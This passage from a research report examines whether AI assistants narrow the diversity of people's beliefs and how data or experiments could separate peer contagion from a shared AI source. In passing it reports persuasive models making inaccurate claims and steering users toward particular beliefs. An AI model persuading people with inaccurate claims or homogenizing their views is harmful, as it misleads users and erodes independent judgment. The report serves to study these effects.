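Assistants can also move people away from many different false beliefs. In the experiments in *Just the Facts* (2026), people described a conspiracy theory they believed and then had three rounds of conversation with GPT-4, which reduced their belief in it. Participants could start with different theories. As people give these up, more of the population accepts the established account of each event, and belief diversity falls.

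However, persuasive assistants can be inaccurate. Hackenburg and colleagues checked the claims their models made and rated 81% as accurate. Models told to rely on facts and evidence were more persuasive but made more mistakes. For a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, this instruction lowered the share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. People who yield to the side with the most factual claims may therefore converge on a false belief.

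### When agreement is a loss

When a question has many good answers, people gain little by agreeing on one. If everyone in a town plants the same vegetables on the same advice, they are no better informed than people in a town with varied gardens, and one pest could ruin every crop. Agreement on a question that is still open can also delay the discovery of a mistake. If most people in a city decide that investors cause high rents, for example, fewer of them will look for evidence about planning rules.

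In *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026) think the loss extends to how people reason. They argue that schools, books and search engines also spread common ideas, but people had to absorb those ideas and adapt them to what they already knew, whereas a language model supplies the finished reasoning. They add that models often work in explicit, sequential steps, which may discourage more abstract or intuitive thinking.

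The evidence that AI assistants change how people think is weaker than the evidence that they change writing style. People who use a model that reasons in steps don't necessarily start reasoning that way themselves, and a person who accepts a polished paragraph may still think as she did before. Melumad and Yun's second experiment offers some support, since people who received a ready-made synthesis gave shallower advice than people who had to combine the same facts themselves. But the experiment used only one task and didn't test for a lasting change in how people think.

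Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani accept that some standardisation is useful. Very diverse groups can find it harder to coordinate, and a common standard of writing can protect people from prejudice against their dialect. They object when a model treats the habits of wealthy, English-speaking countries as the neutral standard, because most of the burden of conforming then falls on people who write or reason differently.

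How firmly people hold the beliefs they take from an assistant also matters. Guingrich and colleagues use the term "belief offloading" for cases where a person forms a belief because of what an AI system wrote, acts on it and keeps it. Their example is a newcomer to Cambridge who asks an assistant where to buy groceries, goes to the upmarket supermarket it suggests and keeps shopping there, although a cheaper one might have suited her better. Hackenburg and colleagues checked whether beliefs lasted, and Leung and Urminsky checked whether they affected a choice, but neither study checked both. Experiments that measure opinions straight after one answer may count many beliefs that people would drop within a week.

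### Belief diversity before and after adoption

The most direct test of narrowing would measure how varied people's beliefs are before and after they adopt AI assistants, and compare the change with that in a similar group who don't adopt them. No published study seems to have done this.

The nearest equivalent is a study of web browsing, *The Impact of LLM Adoption on Online User Behavior*, which uses Comscore's records from 2022 and 2023 to compare people who adopted language models at different times. Their browsing changed little at first. From about 20 weeks after adoption, they made substantially fewer searches and visited smaller websites less often, while their visits to popular websites held steady.

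Smaller websites are likely places to find uncommon explanations, so this could be an early step towards narrower beliefs. But it could be harmless if the assistant passes on what those websites contain, or if people had mostly used them for things unrelated to their opinions. The study covers roughly the first year of ChatGPT, when users were probably more interested in technology than the general population.

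Existing opinion polls can't easily fill the gap. A poll that offers four explanations of high rents can record a shift between them, but it can't detect a fifth that is spreading or a rare one that has disappeared. Researchers would need to let people answer in their own words and sort the answers by the same rules each time. They would also have to make sure that people wrote the answers themselves, a problem that ended Schaeffer and colleagues' pilot. Otherwise, the survey would measure the variety in assistants' answers instead of in people's beliefs.

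## How to tell contagion from a shared source in data

If researchers ran such a survey and found that beliefs in a city had narrowed after people took up AI assistants, they still wouldn't know why. Tenants could have convinced each other that investors cause high rents, or each could have read it in an assistant's answer. Marketing researchers have long faced the same problem with new products, which people may buy because of their friends or because of advertising.

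### What an adoption curve can show

A standard tool for this is the Bass model, from Frank Bass's *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969). Among people who haven't yet adopted, the share who adopt in the next step is

*p* + *qF*

where *F* is the share of the population that has already adopted. The outside influence, *p*, covers advertising and people's own inclination to adopt, and *q* is the influence of earlier adopters. The model has no threshold, because each new adopter adds the same amount of pressure.

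If each step is a month and *p* is 0.02, an assistant persuades 2% of the remaining people every month. When *q* is 0, people don't influence each other, so the adoption rate stays at 2%. When *q* is 0.4, the rate rises to 2.8% in the second month and 3.9% in the third.

| Month | Adopters with *q* = 0 | Adopters with *q* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 4.0% | 4.7% |
| 3 | 5.9% | 8.5% |
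| 5 | 9.6% | 19.8% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 69.3% |
| 15 | 26.1% | 96.6% |
| 20 | 33.2% | 99.8% |

Without peer influence, the adoption curve flattens from the start, because 2% of a shrinking group is fewer people each month. Peer influence makes the curve S-shaped, with new adoptions rising until the ninth month, when 11% of the city adopts, and then falling because few people are left.

Outside influence can also produce an S-curve if it grows over time, so an S-curve alone doesn't show contagion. Suppose *q* is 0 and the assistant persuades 1% of the remaining people in the first month, 2% in the second, 3% in the third and so on, because more of them are using it. New adoptions then rise until the tenth month and fall afterwards, and about 90% of the city has adopted by the twentieth. This seems a realistic possibility because the use of assistants has grown so quickly.

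Differences between people can have the same effect. Van den Bulte and Lilien (2001), in *Medical Innovation Revisited*, give the example of a product whose price falls steadily. If the maximum price people will pay follows a bell curve, sales follow an S-curve even if no buyer knows about any other.

The exact shape of an adoption curve may still give some evidence of what produced it. In *Innovation Diffusion in Heterogeneous Populations*, Young (2009) argues that contagion, social influence and social learning each leave a characteristic "footprint" on the curve. But in a working-paper version, Young warns that the curve is no substitute for good data on individuals. Kandler and Steele found that the typical curve is consistent with either social learning or differences in people's thresholds.

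A mixture of causes is even harder to recognise. Van den Bulte and Joshi (2005), in *New Product Diffusion with Influentials and Imitators*, model a population in which one group follows new developments and another only imitates. Adoption can dip between the two groups, so if a belief spread among assistant users, paused, and then spread among their friends, the pause might hint that the users had seeded it. The model generally fitted 33 sets of adoption data better than rival models did, but Van den Bulte and Joshi stress that a good fit doesn't establish the cause.

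### Doctors, colleagues and drug advertising

In the 1950s, the sociologists James Coleman, Elihu Katz and Herbert Menzel studied how 125 doctors in four Illinois cities took up tetracycline, a new antibiotic. They compared prescription records with lists of the colleagues each doctor consulted. The study became a famous example of contagion, and Centola and Macy cite it as evidence that people wait to see others adopt first.

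Van den Bulte and Lilien noticed that the study had left out marketing. Lederle, the first company to sell tetracycline, budgeted for 105 mailings to every doctor in the United States in the first year, about two a week. When researchers asked the doctors what had first influenced them, 57% credited sales representatives and 7% credited colleagues. Colleagues mattered more later, with 28% of doctors naming them as their last source of information before adopting the drug and 5% naming sales representatives.

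Van den Bulte and Lilien then reanalysed 17 months of data on 121 of the doctors, using four measures of exposure to colleagues who had adopted. When they left out advertising, all four seemed to affect adoption, and the odds of adopting were two to three times as high for the most exposed doctors as for those with no exposure. When they added the number of advertising pages in three medical journals, none of the four effects remained significant, but Lederle's advertising was significant every time.

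In his 1978 paper on thresholds, Granovetter warned against mistaking a shared cause for contagion, using an example from the sociologist Max Weber. When it starts to rain, people on a street put up their umbrellas at about the same time because they are reacting to the rain, not to each other.

The advertising figure was the same for every doctor in a given month, so it can explain only why adoption changed over time. More tellingly, within any one month, doctors with more adopting colleagues weren't significantly more likely to adopt. But with only 121 doctors, the analysis could have missed a modest effect. Van den Bulte and Lilien also acknowledge that it didn't separate hearing about the drug from deciding to use it, so strong advertising could have hidden some of colleagues' influence on the decision. Doctors also had little reason to wait for others to adopt tetracycline, because it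 was a safer version of familiar drugs.

In *Opinion Leadership and Social Contagion in New Product Diffusion*, Iyengar, Van den Bulte and Valente (2011) studied doctors in three cities as they adopted a new drug, and found contagion even after accounting for marketing. Its strength depended on how much earlier adopters used the drug and on whether later adopters saw themselves as opinion leaders.

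An assistant's answers are a shared source, as Lederle's advertising was. A researcher who tracks only tenants and their friends would repeat the original mistake of leaving that source out, so the data must also include what assistants told people about rents each month.

### Similar friends look like influenced friends

Friends tend to resemble each other before either has influenced the other. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, ask why Ian might jump off a bridge if his friend Joey did. Joey's example may have inspired him, the two may have become friends because they both love thrills, or the bridge may be collapsing.

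A shared cause can also look like contagion when its effects appear at different times. Ogburn (2017), in *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data*, imagines two students who become friends because injuries have forced both to give up running. One gains weight within a few months and the other by the end of the school year. The weight gain appears to have spread from one to the other, but the injuries explain both cases.

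Two tenants who meet at a campaign against evictions may both be inclined to blame investors. If one accepts an assistant's explanation in March and the other in May, the second will seem to have followed the first, even if neither influenced the other. Assistants could make this mistake more likely. Leung and Urminsky found that people's questions lean towards what they already believe, so like-minded friends may ask similar questions and get similar answers.

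Adjusting for what both tenants believed in January doesn't solve the problem, because whatever drew them together can keep shaping their beliefs afterwards. Shalizi and Thomas show that researchers who only observe people generally can't separate influence from hidden similarity unless they make strong assumptions or measure the traits that affect either people's friendships or their beliefs.

Some researchers had hoped to detect contagion using one-sided friendships. If Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey doesn't name Ian, Joey probably has more influence on Ian than Ian has on him. A stronger link from Joey to Ian than from Ian to Joey would then suggest contagion. Shalizi and Thomas simulated 400 people who had no influence on each other, 5,000 times. The link was stronger in the expected direction in about 77% of the runs, when a valid test would have given about 50%.

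Contagion can also be mistaken for a shared source. In another simulation, people copied their neighbours' choices at random, and a person's type had no effect on what they chose. Because people of the same type were mostly connected to each other, type and choice soon became correlated, and in one run the correlation reversed direction. If assistant users are mostly friends with other users, a belief could spread among them by chance and look as if it came from the assistant.

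One remedy is to compare a person's friend with someone equally similar to that person who couldn't have influenced them. If the friend's belief better predicts the person's own, the difference is probably due to influence. Another approach estimates influence by inferring people's hidden positions in the network. Shalizi's reading list *Homophily and Influence in Social Networks* includes a 2023 paper he wrote with Edward McFowland on this approach.

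### Broadcasts and chains on Twitter

On social media, researchers can often see who passed something to whom. *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion* (Goel, Anderson and colleagues, 2016) traced about a billion cases in which someone introduced a news story, video, picture or petition to Twitter between July 2011 and June 2012. About 99% of posts were either the original or came from its author's immediate followers. Only one case in 4,000 reached 100 posts, which left about 220,000 to study in detail.

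For each of these, Goel and colleagues calculated the average number of steps between two people who had posted the item. Two people who both took it from one popular account are two steps apart, so a pure broadcast scores about 2. Long chains of people passing an item on score higher.

Broadcasts were important even for the most popular items. Among pictures and videos with at least 10,000 reposts, the median score was below 3. Petitions scored between 7 and 8, possibly because few large accounts broadcast them. For any given size, however, individual cases ranged from almost pure broadcasts to long chains. Yet in a sample that Goel and colleagues plotted, the adoption curves for the purest broadcast and the longest chains had almost the same shape.

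These results make a shared source a more plausible default explanation when something becomes popular quickly. They are weaker evidence about thresholds, because the method attributes each post to a single earlier one. If someone reposted a petition only after three friends had, the data would link the repost to only one of them. Reposting a link also isn't the same as believing it, and conversations about an assistant's answer usually leave no public record.

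### Signs that separate the two explanations

With data on individuals, their friends and their use of assistants, the two explanations make different predictions:

| What to check | Threshold contagion | Shared source |
|---|---|---|
| Number of distinct friends who have adopted | Adoption is rare below a certain number, then jumps | Adoption is about equally likely whatever the number |
| People with no adopting friends | Only seeds adopt | Assistant users adopt as readily as those with adopting friends |
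| Timing around a model update | A slow start, then a rapid rise that includes non-users | Users change soon after the update, and non-users don't |
| Clustering in the network | Adopters form connected patches that grow outwards | Adopters cluster only as much as assistant users do |

The number of adopting friends is informative only when researchers compare people at the same point in time. Once half of a city has adopted a belief, someone with ten contacts will have about five adopters among them even if nobody has influenced anybody. The jump that thresholds predict may also be hard to see, because a population with widely varying thresholds could show a smooth rise in adoption instead. A similar rise occurs without thresholds. If each adopting friend has a 10% chance of persuading someone, her chance of adopting is 10% with one such friend, 19% with two and 27% with three. A smooth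 rise is therefore evidence of peer influence but not of thresholds.

Model updates are most useful when only one company changes its answers, because users of rival assistants can then serve as a comparison. Qiu and colleagues found that the diversity of users' messages turned downwards when a website switched models. This fits a shared source, but they had no users of rival assistants to compare with. Sourati and colleagues measured a gradual loss of variety in Reddit posts, which fits either contagion or a shared source, since both ChatGPT use and imitation between writers would have grown gradually.

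An update that removes an explanation from the assistant's answers could be even more revealing. Tenants who blame investors only because the assistant gave that explanation should drift towards its new answer, but a belief they hold because their friends do could last for years after the update.

### An experiment that could separate them

Researchers could avoid most of these problems by randomly assigning who talks to whom and who uses which source. The following design is this report's own proposal, and its numbers are calculated predictions, not findings.

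Each group of 100 strangers considers a question they know little about, such as why rents have risen in a foreign city. Everyone first reads one of four short articles, each giving a different explanation, so 25 people start with each explanation and the effective number of beliefs is 4. Some groups then use one assistant that favours explanation A. Others use four assistants, each favouring a different explanation, with 25 people on each. The rest use a search engine. In half the groups of each kind, people also discuss the question with ten assigned contacts for a week. At the end, everyone explains the rise in their own words, and coders who don't know which group each answer came from sort the answers.

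Suppose an assistant by itself persuades a fifth of the people who held a different explanation. Suppose also that the search results support all four explanations equally, and that under threshold contagion people switch once six of their ten contacts hold the same rival explanation. The effective number of beliefs in a typical group would then be:

| Source | Discussion | If only the shared source matters | If threshold contagion also occurs |
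|---|---|---|---|
| Same assistant | No | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Same assistant | Yes | 3.8 | About 1 |
| Different assistants | No | 4 | 4 |
| Different assistants | Yes | 4 | About 4 |
| Search | No | 4 | 4 |
| Search | Yes | 4 | About 4 |

The shared assistant raises explanation A from 25% to 40% of the group. Without discussion, the share stays at 40%. With discussion, about 17% of the people who hold other explanations already have six contacts who favour A, and when they switch, they push others past the threshold until nearly everyone favours A. In the groups with different assistants or search, no explanation has a lead, so few people switch and the changes mostly cancel out.

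The most important comparison is therefore between groups that share an assistant and talk to each other, and groups that share one but don't talk. A large fall in the number without discussion would mean that the shared source can narrow beliefs on its own. For example, if the assistant persuaded half of the people who disagreed with it, the number would drop to 2.9 before anyone had spoken. A small fall in both kinds of group would be harder to interpret. If the assistant persuaded only 10%, the cascade would stall with the number still above 3.7, even though people had thresholds.

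Beliefs could also narrow further when friends talk if they average their views. To distinguish averaging from threshold contagion, researchers could show each participant A from a randomly chosen number of contacts. Under averaging, each additional contact should move a person's confidence by a similar amount, whereas under threshold contagion most people should change only when the number of contacts reaches their threshold. Researchers could also tell some groups that everyone used the same assistant, to see whether people discount friends who repeat one source.

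Groups can tip towards different explanations by chance, so researchers should calculate the effective number of explanations both within each group and across all groups with the same source and discussion rule. They should also treat groups, not people, as the units of comparison because, as Ogburn explains, people who influence each other provide less independent information than the same number of strangers. By Ogburn's formula, if 1,000 people each have ten friends whose beliefs correlate with theirs at 0.1, and nobody else's do, they count as 500 independent people. Twenty groups for each row of the table would require 12,000 participants, far fewer than Hackenburg and colleagues recruited.

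*Field Experiments of Social Influence and Contagion with AI-Assisted Bots* (Oda, Tsvetkova and colleagues, 2025) describes a design for field experiments on Reddit, Wikipedia and the charity site DonorsChoose. Human accounts and clearly labelled bots give comments, awards or donations, choosing recipients at random, by emotion or by likely success. The researchers measure how recipients and observers respond. Because the bots approach people instead of answering their questions, the design tests AI accounts as peers rather than as a shared source. The July 2025 conference abstract contains no results.

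Agarwal's 2026 experiment with Google's AI Overviews comes closer to testing a shared source, but its results are about clicks and searches. If a similar experiment also asked participants and their friends what they believed, it could show what people take directly from the answers and how much of it they pass on.
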